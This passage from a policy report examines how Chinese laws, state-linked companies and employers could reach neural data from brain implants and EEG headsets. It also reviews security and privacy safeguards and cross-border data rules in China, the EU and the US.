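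The narrower reading fits the text better on what agencies should be looking for. Tanner is more convincing on what happens when a hospital refuses, because Article 27 lets people report abuses but doesn't suspend the demand during an investigation. But the dispute matters less for a patient like Lin than the attention to Article 7 suggests, because even if the narrower reading is right, Article 35 of the Data Security Law still obliges the hospital to cooperate with an approved request in a criminal case.

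The drafting history is also inconclusive. A draft from May 2017 named "enterprises" among those who must help, while the final law refers only to organisations and citizens. Tanner sees the change as a softening, but one that may bring companies little relief. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, written for Sweden's National Knowledge Centre on China, thinks the drafters deliberately chose a word that covers every type of organisation. Neuracle would find it hard to argue that it isn't an organisation, and officials could in any case approach its employees as citizens.

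Carlsson also argues that the law confirmed what Chinese citizens already had to do. Whatever Article 7 says, people find it hard to refuse the authorities because the party controls the state and the courts. This is the most persuasive point in the debate. If it is right, a hospital would probably have complied in 2016 as well, and a more carefully worded article would not have protected Lin much.

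Other states can compel disclosure too. US agencies issue national security letters, which demand information and can forbid the recipient to reveal the request. Tanner notes that American companies and foundations have challenged such letters in federal court, and the chance to do so before an independent judge is the main difference from China. No hospital in either country can honestly promise that the authorities will never see a patient's data. A consent form could instead promise that the hospital will ask for a written request that names the legal basis, hand over only the data needed to satisfy it, and tell the patient unless the law forbids it.

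### State-backed makers and military laboratories

The state can use a legal power more easily when it already has a connection to whoever holds the data. Among the Chinese implant companies, NeuCyber, which makes Beinao-1, has the closest known connection to the state. According to China Brief's *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC’s AI Push*, the Beijing municipal government set up the company, and the city's science commission supported the chip and promised to speed up its trials. Techstrong IT describes NeuCyber as owned by the Chinese government, but also reports that it was looking for investors, so the state's current share is uncertain.

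Ownership would let officials choose managers and see the accounts. It wouldn't by itself entitle them to see a patient's recordings, because the company would still need a legal ground under the PIPL to share them. But a manager appointed by the city may be less inclined to question a request from the city. A Beinao-1 patient has more reason than most to ask which recordings the hospital shares with the company.

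The military connection is less direct. Qiyuan Lab, a Beijing AI laboratory with 1,000 to 2,000 staff, is led by Liao Xiangke, a major general in the People's Liberation Army and an expert in machine learning. China Brief used job advertisements to trace the lab's interest in brain research. The lab set up a "bio-intelligence" department in early 2023, and by March 2025 it was recruiting interns in BCIs and neuroimaging algorithms and a supervisor for an animal testing facility. It also claims a network of more than 50 doctoral supervisors at partner institutions, including Tsinghua University, where researchers developed NEO.

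This is good evidence that an institution under a serving general wants to do BCI research, but China Brief doesn't show that any patient's recordings have reached the lab. An animal facility suggests experiments on animals, and the supervisors may work on topics far from implants. Qiyuan is in the same district as the developers of Beinao-1, but so are many of Beijing's technology companies.

*Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2024) covers 663 Chinese papers relevant to enhancing healthy people's abilities. Of these, 24 (3.6 percent) had a first author from the National University of Defense Technology, compared with 95 from Tianjin University. The study deliberately excluded military applications, so these counts can't measure how much BCI work the military does. It also mentions that the military's 301 Hospital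 supported a Nankai University project on electrodes that reach the motor cortex through a vein. A patient at a military hospital has reason to ask who can access their data, but such hospitals treat patients and do medical research in many countries, so military involvement alone doesn't show that the purpose is a weapon.

Public insurance is a more ordinary way for the state to get patient data. China's National Healthcare Security Administration gave NEO a billing code within 48 hours of its approval (Platt, 2026). From a claim, a state body would normally learn who had the operation, where and at what cost. That information is already sensitive, but the insurer has no obvious need for brain signals.

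The questions in this table would help a patient find out which routes are open.

| Route | Data it could carry | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the hospital or maker | Anything they store, including decoded text | Who checks the request, and does the hospital keep a record of it? |
| State shareholder | Whatever the company's managers release | Can anyone outside the technical team open patients' files? |
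| Public health insurance | Name, diagnosis, operation and cost | Does any claim include recordings or usage logs? |
| National data pool | Coded recordings from many hospitals | Who keeps the list that links codes to names? |
| Military or university research | Recordings that a hospital shares | Does the consent form name the institution? |

The information an official could get depends on the device. A log from NEO might show that its user was awake and wearing the glove at nine in the evening, much as a fitness tracker would. Lin's archive would reveal far more. Investigators can already ask a messaging company for her texts, but a conversation at the kitchen table normally leaves no record, and her implant's software would create one if it saved the text. The hospital can't hand over text it doesn't have, so a short storage period protects her better than any promise to resist a request.

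### Interests behind the warnings and the praise

The US Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) to examine how biotechnology affects national security. Its staff published *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* in September 2026, after a meeting in April with experts from industry, venture capital, universities and government. The staff argue that China is overtaking the United States, that armed forces could use brain-computer interfaces to control swarms of drones, and that treating brain data as a "strategic resource" could bring enormous advantages in AI and patient care. The paper doesn't necessarily represent the commission's official positions.

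The analysis is useful evidence of how US security bodies see the technology, but it isn't a neutral study of Chinese patients' privacy. The staff ask Congress for a national strategy, quicker trials, a clearer route to approval and insurance coverage, all of which would help American BCI companies. Their drone example cites an article about research for the US military. They also recommend a "Web of Biological Data" that would make neural data from American institutions easier to combine, much like China's planned data centre, so they object less to pooling brain data than to China doing it first.

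NSCEB's staff write in their analysis that competitors such as China have no privacy or security rules specific to neural data "to slow them down". This is correct about binding rules, but the staff don't mention that the PIPL already covers health information. Bettelheim (2026), in *Brain implants fuel U.S.-China bioscience rivalry*, repeated the claim without that qualification, and a reader could easily conclude that Chinese patients have no legal protection at all.

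American counterintelligence officials have a similar incentive to warn of risks. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) told US companies that China's security laws give its government "expanded legal grounds" for accessing data the companies hold in China. This describes the laws' wording fairly, but it is not evidence that anyone has used them to obtain data from an implant.

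Chinese state media have the opposite interest. In May 2026 Beijing Review (2026) described national policy as "the powerful fuel that accelerates China's BCI engine". State outlets do print criticism of the technology. China Daily's *Risks and benefits of BCI call for clear eye* (2026), for instance, is an interview with the head of the Beijing Medical Ethics Association about its challenges and potential. But an outlet that can discuss ethical risks in general may still be unable to report that a security agency took a patient's file, so the absence of such reports is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

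### No documented case of state access

There appears to be no publicly documented case of the Chinese state obtaining an implant user's neural data. NSCEB's staff cite none, though one would have strengthened their argument. Their paper is short and mostly about American competitiveness, so the omission is only modest evidence.

The absence of cases would be more reassuring if patients were likely to hear about them. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires organisations to protect any intelligence secrets they know, and the PIPL lets state bodies skip notification when it would impede their work. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that officials have obtained at least one implant user's data, and that the public would learn of such a case one time in 20. These numbers are invented. Hearing of no case should then lower the estimate only slightly:

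(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 9.5 percent

If the public would learn of half of all such cases, the same lack of public reports would lower the probability to about 5.3 percent. A legal requirement to publish the number of requests each year, even without patients' names, would make a lack of reports more informative.

There is also reason to think access has been rare, if it has happened. Only about 120 people in China have lived with an implant for more than a month, most of their devices decode movement, and officials can usually learn more from a phone. This argument will weaken if thousands of people start using implants to speak.

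### Caps in Hangzhou and headbands in Jinhua

Employers and schools in China have already monitored people's brain activity, using headsets rather than implants. Chen's 2018 South China Morning Post article *‘Forget the Facebook leak’* reported that production workers at Hangzhou Zhongheng Electric wore caps with wireless sensors. The sensors streamed brainwave data to computers that analysed it for signs of depression, anxiety or rage. The company said managers used the data to adjust the pace of production and the length and frequency of breaks. Deayea, a Shanghai manufacturer, said train drivers on the Beijing-Shanghai high-speed line regularly wore its devices.

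Scientists and companies involved told Chen that the projects had government backing. That could mean funding, approval or something closer to direction, and it doesn't establish that officials received any worker's data. Infosecurity Magazine describes the headgear as a required part of the uniform, so workers had little choice about wearing it. Sapien Labs' *Ethics in EEG* explains that managers could reassign workers or take them off duty if their state of mind seemed unsuitable for the job.

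The caps probably could not do what their makers claimed. Sapien Labs cites experts who object that dry electrodes give a poor signal and that electrical activity from muscles contaminates it. The power company State Grid Zhejiang credited the technology with a two billion yuan rise in profits, a claim MIT Technology Review found "incredibly doubtful". To support that figure, the company would at least have to compare similar workers with and without caps over the same period. It is unclear whether any of these workplaces still use the caps.

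Poor accuracy protects the thoughts of the person wearing the cap, but a wrong reading can still harm that person. If the software wrongly flags a worker as depressed, the worker may lose shifts, and managers who believe the score have no reason to check it.

In September 2019, Xiaoshun Central Primary School in Jinhua, also in Zhejiang province, started using BrainCo headbands donated by a former pupil who had invested in the company. The headbands measured electrical signals from the brain, and an algorithm turned these into an attention score. In one exercise, each child's score controlled a rocket on a screen at the front of the class, and the rocket slowed when the child's attention seemed to drift.

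BrainCo said that pupils wore the headbands for half an hour twice a week, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese parents stop school from using brain-monitoring headbands on their kids*. The company also insisted that teachers couldn't see individual pupils' data, and Zhuang, a reporter for the same newspaper, writes that it said it hadn't designed the headbands to monitor children's brains. The last two claims are hard to reconcile with the rocket race, which showed the whole room something about each child's score.

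The trial ended within days of a Wall Street Journal report that caused a public outcry in October. Sixth Tone reported that education officials ordered the school to stop. A district official quoted by the South China Morning Post said the school had suspended the headbands although parents and teachers liked them. The newspaper's other article said parents had asked for the halt because they were worried about privacy. The official had reason to play down complaints, since the local authorities had known about the headbands all along. State media also covered the halt, including in *School stops using brain monitors for students* (Ma, 2019).

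The protest stopped one trial, but four years later BrainCo was chosen to supply headbands to schoolchildren in Ningxia, a region where Muslim minorities live under tight controls. Hunterbrook's *The “Harvard” Startup That Became A “Little Dragon” in China* cites a contract for the deal and suggests that it may suit the state's surveillance goals. The contract is evidence of a sale to schools, but not of how children used the headbands or whether security officials saw the results.

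### From headsets to implants

These cases show that Chinese employers and schools have been willing to monitor brain activity before anyone had shown that the devices worked, and that local officials sometimes objected only after the public did. They show much less about implants, because a factory can buy caps to watch its workers but has no part in the surgery that places an implant to treat a patient. NEO is also approved only for adults. The workplace and school trials began before the PIPL took effect in 2021, and a school would now need a parent's consent to handle the brain data of a child under 14.

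Electrodes inside the skull record a far clearer signal than the Hangzhou caps, so the fact that the caps probably failed is no reason to dismiss fears about implants. The caps are also not evidence that implants reveal emotions, since an employer may learn little about mood from an implant over the hand or mouth area. Old recordings could become more informative, however. Nita Farahany, the Duke University ethicist, told Hunterbrook that AI can now find signal in what people used to dismiss as noise. AI can only do this if the electrodes picked up the information in the first place, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that recordings are safe to keep because nobody can interpret them today.

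A worker can also take off the cap at the end of a shift, while Lin would have to stop speaking to prevent an employer or official from getting new recordings.

Employers' access to neural data could soon matter, because one StairMed user already makes phone calls through an e-commerce business's logistics software. The business needs to know about the calls, but not the brain signals behind them. An employer might argue that it needs the signals to manage its staff, which Article 13 of the PIPL accepts as a legal ground if the use is necessary under lawful workplace rules or a collective contract. The employer would struggle to show this necessity for a job that consists of phone calls, since it can judge the work from the calls themselves. Before starting such a job, an implant user can ask the maker to keep the decoder's account separate from the employer's software and to confirm in writing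 that the employer will receive no signal files, fatigue scores or usage logs.

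## Checking security and privacy safeguards in the device and its software

A maker's written promise to keep Lin's signal files from her employer depends on how well its software protects them. The promise does little to protect her if any phone in the room can connect to her implant, or if an engineer can copy her archive without leaving a trace. Her hospital can test some of these safeguards before she goes home and ask the maker for evidence of the rest.

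### A checklist for the implant

Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025) give security advice for wireless BCIs in *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*. The team, based mostly at Yale, imagined an average patient and sorted possible attacks by how close the attacker must be, from handling the device to connecting over the internet from another country. They judged remote attacks the greater danger because few people can physically reach an implanted device.

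Most of this is a model, and its scenarios of hijacked movement or an attack on millions of users are predictions. The team did not break into an implant. Other researchers have demonstrated attacks. One group remotely attacked an insulin pump in 2011, and others have since fooled BCI decoders with altered signals. Schroder and colleagues also reproduce a 2020 survey in which none of seven earlier BCI designs, including Neuralink's, encrypted its data. The survey is weak evidence about NEO today because it is old, some of the seven designs appear to be research prototypes, and none is a Chinese implant in this report's table.

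The first four rows below adapt the team's recommendations. The team gives no advice on logging or lost connections, so the last two rows are inferences from how patients use their implants.

| Safeguard | What the maker should provide | What the hospital can check |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Separate logins for viewing data and changing settings, which the patient can cancel | That a cancelled login no longer works |
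| Encryption of the wireless link | Encryption of everything that leaves the implant, with different keys for each patient | An independent test report that covers the link |
| Signed updates | An implant that rejects unsigned software and can return to the last working version | A demonstration of a failed update on a spare unit |
| Network exposure | Internet access that the patient can switch off, and a list of paired devices | That a phone removed from the list can't reconnect |
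| Logging | A record of logins, exports, setting changes and updates that staff can't edit | That opening a file creates an entry |
| Lost connection | A safe stop, a warning, and no delayed commands when the link returns | What happens when staff switch off the receiver in a supervised session |

Schroder and colleagues ask for integrity checks when an update is downloaded, transferred and installed. A simple check shows that a file arrived undamaged. A digital signature also shows who made it, because only the maker has the secret signing key. Implants may stay in place for 12 to 15 years, so the maker should say how long it will supply updates and offer a way to install them without surgery.

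If Lin logs in by entering a password through her implant, the decoder turns it into text, and the computer may save it. A physical key that her daughter holds would avoid this. The unlocking phrase that kept one American participant's inner speech off the screen could not replace the key, because it doesn't check who is connecting to the device.

The team's advice on network exposure also needs adapting, because the team assumes that a BCI needs a connection only at intervals, to transfer data or change settings. NEO and a speech implant like Lin's use their short-range link whenever the patient is using them. The maker should therefore let the patient turn off the internet connection without turning off the link to her bedside computer.

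The right response to a lost connection depends on what the implant controls. A wheelchair should normally stop. A glove needs to open slowly and have a manual release, because springing open could spill hot tea and staying shut could trap the user's fingers. Lin needs another way to call for help if the connection fails, such as a switch or a card she can look at.

Encryption can't protect a decoder from a signal that someone altered before it reached the software. In *SAFE*, Jia, Chen and Wu (2026) tested such alterations on stored scalp recordings at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan. On one set with six kinds of imagined movement, small alterations cut an ordinary decoder's average accuracy from 35.5 to 10.3 percent when the attacker knew the decoder's inner workings, and to 26.2 percent when the attacker didn't. Chance was 16.7 percent. A decoder that the team had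 trained on altered signals fell from 41.9 to 27.8 percent when the attacker knew its inner workings. These results are a good reason to protect the decoder file as carefully as the recordings, although they don't show that anyone could alter a patient's signal in real life.

### Does removing names protect a person?

Hospitals often replace patients' names with codes before sharing recordings. In *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue that this is not enough, because many features of a recording come from the person's brain structure and long-term physiology, and these features remain in the file after the hospital deletes the name. The team works at the PLA Information Engineering University, a Chinese military institution.

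Experiments with EEG support the argument. *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG* (Muhaimin and Nagarajan, 2026) used two public collections of recordings, from 9 and 54 people who each imagined movements in two sessions. Software learned each person's pattern from the first session and was then tested on identifying who produced each short recording in the second. The best of five methods was right 90.8 percent of the time in both collections, compared with 11.1 and 1.9 percent by chance. Combining all the recordings in a session raised accuracy to 100 percent for the smaller group but left it almost unchanged, at 90.7 percent, for the larger.

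Matching two recordings doesn't reveal a name unless one of them already has a name attached. In *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026) make this distinction when rating 34 types of brain data. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts gave raw EEG a 2 for the likelihood of identifying someone and a 3 for the likelihood of telling people apart. Measures of the strength of different brain rhythms scored 2.5 and 4. The experts considered naming unlikely mainly because no large public database links brain patterns to names. That is reassuring if a stranger finds a file, but much less so if a hospital or implant maker has it, because they may also hold such a database.

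The panel rated only non-invasive data from people without visible abnormalities. Implant users are easier to recognise from details other than their brain signals. A file describing a woman with ALS and two 256-channel implants in Shanghai fits Li, whose operation was in the news, and probably nobody else. Hospitals can reduce this risk by removing dates, locations and unusual device details from shared files.

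It should also keep head scans out of them. Unaltered CT and MRI scans were the only data the panel classed as identifiable, because software can reconstruct a face from them. Pernet and colleagues cite a study of 182 people in which commercial face recognition matched 92 to 98 percent of reconstructed faces to the right photograph. In another study, which used scans with the face removed, software picked the right person 9.6 percent of the time from 157 candidates and 0.03 percent of the time from 865,000. China has roughly 120 long-term implant users, a group about as small as the pool of 157.

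There appears to be no published test of this kind on implanted electrodes. Fixed electrode positions and faulty channels could give each implant a lasting signature, or changes in the signal over months could make that signature harder to recognize. A device maker could find out which happens by labeling two recording sessions from each patient with different codes and measuring how often software links the two sessions to the same patient.

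Muhaimin and Nagarajan also tested a defence that adjusts how the channels vary together, so that each person's average pattern and the spread around it resemble the group's. The best attack then matched 15.6 percent of recordings in the smaller collection and 9.9 percent in the larger. Accuracy in decoding imagined movements fell by 7.0 and 2.1 percentage points, respectively. The 9.9 percent match rate is still five times chance, and a different kind of attack might do better.

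Artificial recordings are another option. In *Bridging Privacy and Utility*, Fuhrmeister, Pelzer and colleagues (2025) generated EEG that was much harder to match to a person but still useful for identifying sleep stages. A developer would have to show separately that such data could train a speech decoder, which needs different details from the recordings.

### Detecting whose data trained a model

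A membership test tries to determine whether a particular recording was used to train a model. If a model was trained only on recordings from people with ALS, a positive result for Lin would reveal her illness. She could also use the test to check whether a developer had kept a promise to leave her data out.

*Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (Tai, 2026), a study from Anhui University, reports membership tests on classifiers built on top of large EEG models. Each evaluation used public data from 10 to 60 people. The tests had AUC scores between 0.50 and 0.70. AUC is the probability that a recording from the training set looks more like a training example than one from outside it does, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. Even 0.70 would be poor evidence in a dispute between Lin and a developer, though a test that combined many hours of her recordings might be stronger.

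A model's output can be unsafe to share even when a membership test is weak. Tai also examined embeddings, the lists of numbers that a large model computes from a recording. A company might share these instead of the recording itself. Simple software could recover information about the strength of brain rhythms from embeddings, even for people whose data it wasn't trained on, though Tai did not recover whole recordings or diagnose anyone. A hospital that promises not to share "brain signals" should say whether the promise covers embeddings.

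### Decoding on the device and sending only commands

The simplest way to protect a neural recording is to keep it on the implant, which would decode the signal itself and transmit only the result. However, an implant has very little electrical power available for decoding. Schroder and colleagues use a safety limit of 15 milliwatts, because a device that uses more could heat the surrounding tissue. They describe a research design called HALO that stays within this limit while reading 96 channels, detecting intended movements and encrypting its data. This makes on-implant decoding plausible for a device like NEO, which only has to recognise an attempt to grasp.

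Speech is harder because a 14 GB language model won't run on such an implant. Lin's practical choice is between a computer beside her bed and a company's server. If the decoder and language model stay on the bedside computer, no outside company has to receive her signals or text, but the hospital has to buy a good enough computer, keep it secure and repair it when it fails.

Sending only commands protects a NEO user's privacy more than Lin's. A NEO command might be "close" or "open", which reveals little beyond when the person used the glove, whereas Lin's command is the sentence itself, which is her most readable data.

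Deleting the signal also has drawbacks, because engineers can't retrain a decoder on recordings they no longer have, or find out why it chose the wrong word. A reasonable compromise is to save signals only during calibration sessions that the patient starts, and to delete the rest after decoding. *From Neurons to Conversation*, a 2026 review of speech BCIs, recommends collecting and keeping as little data as possible. It also recommends letting users make and change separate choices about inner speech, stored conversations and cloud processing.

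### Training across hospitals without pooling recordings

As in the Tsinghua data exchange, federated learning leaves the recordings at each hospital and sends only the hospital's version of the model to a central server. The server averages the versions, giving more weight to hospitals with more data:

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₖwₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

Here *w* stands for the model's parameters and *n* for the number of recordings at each hospital. The server sends the average back and the hospitals repeat the process, often for dozens of rounds.

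Jia and colleagues measured how much this reduces accuracy. They treated each person as a separate participant and tested the finished model on someone whose data they had not used to train it. The figures are balanced accuracy, which counts each type of answer equally. The last two rows cover the brain's response when a person notices a target.

| EEG task | People | Pooled training | Ordinary federated learning | The team's method |
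|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six imagined movements | 10 | 38.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| Four imagined movements | 9 | 50.8% | 43.2% | 53.5% |
| Two imagined movements | 14 | 77.5% | 70.8% | 78.1% |
| Noticing a target, healthy people | 10 | 80.8% | 77.2% | 81.6% |
| Noticing a target, people with ALS | 8 | 70.8% | 70.8% | 71.5% |

Ordinary federated learning was up to 7.6 percentage points less accurate than training on pooled data, while the team's own method beat pooled training every time. Much of that gain came from a better way of adjusting for differences between people, which the pooled models apparently didn't use. The results therefore show that hospitals can keep their data separate without losing accuracy, but not that doing so makes a model more accurate.

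Another approach gives each person a small final layer of their own and shares the rest of the model. *Personalised federated learning for Riemannian and Euclidean EEG decoding*, published in September 2026, reports that this beat pooled training on three datasets of imagined movements. It also warns that the shared parameters may still leak information about the recordings. Jia and colleagues say their method protects privacy because the recordings stay where they are, but they didn't test for such leaks. A hospital can reduce the risk with secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the hospitals' combined update.

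### Differential privacy and its cost

The Tsinghua exchange uses differential privacy to limit any one patient's influence on its artificial data. Sadiq and Toorani (2026), in *Differentially Private EEG Feature Anonymization*, give the standard definition, in which the small number δ allows for a rare failure of that limit:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

*D* and *D′* are two datasets that differ only in one patient's data. *M* is the procedure that adds random noise, and *S* is a set of possible results. The inequality must hold for every such pair of datasets and every *S*.

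Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a dataset includes Lin's recordings rather than another patient's in their place. The odds that it includes Lin's are then 1 to 9. If we ignore δ, seeing the published result can multiply those odds by at most e^ε.

| ε | e^ε | Highest probability the insurer could reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 45% |
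| 10 | 22,026 | 99.96% |

These are upper limits, and a real insurer might learn much less, but at ε = 10 the guarantee alone rules out almost nothing.

Sadiq and Toorani found that even this weak setting could ruin the data. They used 122 EEG files from 17 patients, five of whom had epilepsy, and summarised each patient in 363 numbers. Without noise, their software classified 12 of the 17 correctly. With noise at ε = 10, it labelled all 17 as having epilepsy and got only five right, so accuracy fell from 70.6 to 29.4 percent. Balanced accuracy fell from 67.5 to 50 percent, which is no better than chance. It is a fairer measure here because labelling all 17 patients healthy would also have been 70.6 percent accurate.

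The amount of noise explains the failure. The method limited the Euclidean length of each patient's list to 2, so a typical number in it was at most about 0.1 (2/√363). The noise added to each number had a standard deviation of 2.0, about 19 times as large. The study tried only one random draw of noise on a very small group, so the exact loss is uncertain. Publishing a noisy record for every patient is also an especially damaging way to use differential privacy. Adding noise to a model trained on thousands of people can do less damage, because much of the noise averages out.

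Implant makers don't have thousands of patients. *Differentially Private Federated Class-Incremental Learning for EEG Mental State Classification* (Gül, Gülümser and colleagues, 2026) studied a federation of five participants with EEG headsets. It reported a differential privacy guarantee with an ε of about 10.4 and no statistically detectable loss of accuracy, though such a small study could easily miss one. The guarantee covered only the model's last layer, which has 325 of its 23,909 parameters, and the rest went to the server without noise. Even for that layer, an ε of 10.4 allows the probability of a given output to change by a factor of about 33,000 depending on whether the protected data were included.

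Where a developer adds the noise also matters. Tai trained classifiers with differential privacy at ε = 4 and 8, but the underlying embeddings leaked as much as before because the noise protected only the classifier. When a company says it uses differential privacy, Lin's hospital should ask for the value of ε, which parts of the system are covered, and whether the protection applies to all of a patient's recordings or only one short segment.

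### What Chinese implant makers are known to use

Public accounts of NEO, Beinao-1, NeuroXess and StairMed don't show that any maker decodes neural signals on the implant, trains with federated learning or uses differential privacy. Fox News called for encryption, strict access controls, medical-grade testing and clear update policies from the start, but didn't report which of these NEO has. The makers may still use some or all of these safeguards. Companies rarely publish security details, and Neuracle may have described its safeguards in the file it submitted under the NMPA's cybersecurity guidance.

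Chinese universities are working on the problem, but the studies by Tai and by Jia and colleagues used scalp recordings, and the Tsinghua data exchange that offers federated training is a prototype. The nearest example involving electrodes inside the skull is a 7-billion-parameter language model that Yuan and colleagues adapted so that hospitals could run it locally, and it is also research software. A patient considering any of the four implants can ask the maker for a diagram showing where the decoder runs, what data leaves the room and who holds the encryption keys.

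## Checking which rules apply when the device or data leave China

The maker's diagram should also show which country each computer is in. Once recordings cross a border, both countries' laws may apply to them, and the regulator in the country with the stronger law may have no power over the company that holds them.

The three cases in this table are invented because no example of a foreign NEO patient or a sale abroad appears to be public. Yicai Global's report on the first 14 commercial NEO operations mentions neither. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law.

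| Case | Laws that apply | Who could enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, from Munich, gets a speech implant in Shanghai and flies home | PIPL for what the hospital and maker do in China; probably the GDPR for what the implant records in Germany | Chinese authorities and courts; German regulators, with difficulty |
| A hospital in Munich buys the implant from its Chinese maker | EU medical device law and the GDPR; also the PIPL if the maker handles recordings in China | German regulators and courts; Chinese authorities for what happens in China |
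| Lin's hospital in Shanghai sends her recordings to a laboratory in California | PIPL for the transfer; US law for the laboratory | Chinese authorities against the hospital; US authorities against the laboratory, if any of their rules apply |

Anna's nationality makes no difference in Shanghai, because Article 3 of the PIPL covers the handling of anyone's personal information inside China. She can ask for a copy of her data or withdraw consent, just as Lin can. It is harder to work out which rules apply when she goes home and the maker's server in Shanghai keeps receiving her signals. The GDPR applies to companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour there. Under European Data Protection Board guidelines, regular reports on a person's health count as monitoring.

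A German regulator could then order the maker to delete Anna's recordings, but it would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets in Europe. European regulators have fined the American face-recognition company Clearview AI more than €90 million and have had great trouble collecting the fines. Anna would be safer if she took home a copy of her recordings and a decoder that works without the server in Shanghai.

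Regulators have more leverage in the second case because the maker wants to keep selling. Platt points out that any device sold in the EU must meet EU rules, wherever it comes from. A maker outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, and a German patient can sue the hospital in a German court.

### China's rules on sending data abroad

Under Article 39 of the PIPL, Lin's hospital must notify her and get her separate consent before it sends her data to California, much as it must before sharing the data with another handler in China. It must also tell her how to exercise her rights against the laboratory. Article 38 then gives the hospital three main routes for the transfer: a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration, certification by a specialist body, or a standard contract drafted by the administration. Whichever route it uses, the hospital must take steps to ensure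 that the laboratory protects her data to the PIPL's standard. Letting an engineer in California open files on a server in Shanghai also counts as sending the files abroad.

The Cyberspace Administration eased these rules in March 2024. For most handlers, the route now depends on how many people's data they have sent abroad since January 1 of the current year.

| Number of people | Ordinary personal information | Sensitive personal information |
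|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10,000 | No special route | Standard contract or certification |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | No special route | Security assessment |
| 100,000 to 999,999 | Standard contract or certification | Security assessment |
| 1 million or more | Security assessment | Security assessment |

The change mainly helped companies with ordinary customer data. A hospital that sends a single patient's brain recordings abroad normally still needs a contract or certificate. But the security assessment, in which officials examine the transfer beforehand, starts at 10,000 people, and China has only roughly 120 long-term implant users. Smaller transfers need an assessment only if the recordings count as important data or the sender runs critical information infrastructure. Article 40 also requires operators of such infrastructure, and handlers above a size the administration sets, to store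 personal information in China.

Some transfers are exempt from all three routes. One exemption covers data that a handler must send abroad to fulfil a contract with the person, which could apply to Anna if her contract includes follow-up care in Munich. It would not cover a research project in California. Another exemption covers data that a company collects abroad, processes in China and sends back without adding personal information from China. A maker that tuned Munich patients' decoders with Chinese patients' recordings might lose this exemption, but only if the resulting decoders count as the Chinese patients' personal information, which is unsettled.

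The rules can also apply to a language model provider. If Yuan and colleagues ran their test of GPT-5 on servers outside China, their patients' decoded syllables left the country. That would count as an export of personal information if anyone could link the syllables to a patient.

Article 41 forbids handlers from giving personal information stored in China to a foreign court or police force without the Chinese authorities' approval. This protects Lin from an American court order addressed to her hospital, but not from one addressed to the laboratory that already has a copy. It could also work against Anna if she sued the maker in Germany and the court asked for her recordings as evidence, because the maker would need approval in China before handing them over.

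### The American rule on data going to China

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) covers data going the other way, from the United States to China. It restricts, and sometimes bans, deals that give Chinese companies access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. Occidental College's *DOJ Sensitive Data Rule* compares it to an export control. According to CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, the rule took effect on April 8, 2025 and treats Hong Kong and Macau as part of China.

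*What is “Bulk U.S. Sensitive Personal Data”?* (2025) lists the six categories of data covered by the U.S. rule: personal identifiers, precise location, biometric identifiers, genetic and similar biological data, health data and financial data. Neural data are not a separate category, but implant recordings would probably count as health data, which the rule defines as information that reveals or describes a person's physical or mental health. The rule applies to health data once a deal involves more than 10,000 Americans within 12 months. China has far fewer long-term implant users than that, of any nationality, but a company selling headsets could reach the threshold much sooner.

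The rule also treats similar data flows differently. Its ban on selling or licensing data covers recipients that did not collect the data directly from the people it describes. If an American patient's implant sent signals straight to its maker in Shanghai, that ban would probably not apply. If an American hospital collected the signals and hired the Chinese maker to analyse them, the rule would treat this as a vendor agreement and, above the threshold, require security measures. The rule does not exempt existing contracts, according to Davis Polk's *DOJ finalizes rule restricting sensitive data transfers to countries of concern*.

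The American rule is stricter than the PIPL in that it covers bulk data even when they are anonymised or encrypted. CCIA (2024), a technology industry group, complained that the proposed definition risked covering bulk personal data of every kind, but the department kept the wording on anonymised and encrypted data.

The Justice Department's rule on foreign access to US data is meant to protect national security. Davis Polk describes a concern that China could use the data for espionage or blackmail. The department's National Security Division runs the programme, according to Nelson Mullins' *New DOJ Rule on Foreign Access to U.S. Data*. The rule does not give American implant users the right to see a recording or have it deleted.

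### Protection in Europe

The GDPR treats health data as a special category, so its stricter rules cover recordings from a medical implant even though it does not mention brain data. A handler needs explicit consent or another listed ground, such as providing medical care. Patients can ask for copies and deletion, complain to an independent regulator and claim compensation. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Like the PIPL, the GDPR does not cover anonymous data.

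Suppose the Munich hospital lets the maker's engineers in Shanghai log in to fix decoders. The EU has not recognised China as giving equivalent data protection, so the hospital would normally rely on a standard contract with the maker. It would also check whether Chinese law, including the state's powers to demand data, would prevent the maker from honouring that contract. In May 2025, Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could open European users' data remotely and the company had not shown that the data had equivalent protection there. The hospital would face the same question about whether data the engineers could open from Shanghai was protected, even if it stayed on the server in Munich.

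EU medical device law puts implants like these in its highest risk class and requires security against unauthorised access. The GDPR still applies to medical data, so patients have both protections. Device law does much less to limit commercial reuse of the data, and the same is true of China's device approval. The EU's AI Act also bans some uses. Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026) notes that the Act forbids AI systems that recognise emotions at work or in schools, and that the United States has no federal law against them. The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, so an employer might try to justify a fatigue monitor for drivers on safety grounds.

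### American laws that name neural data

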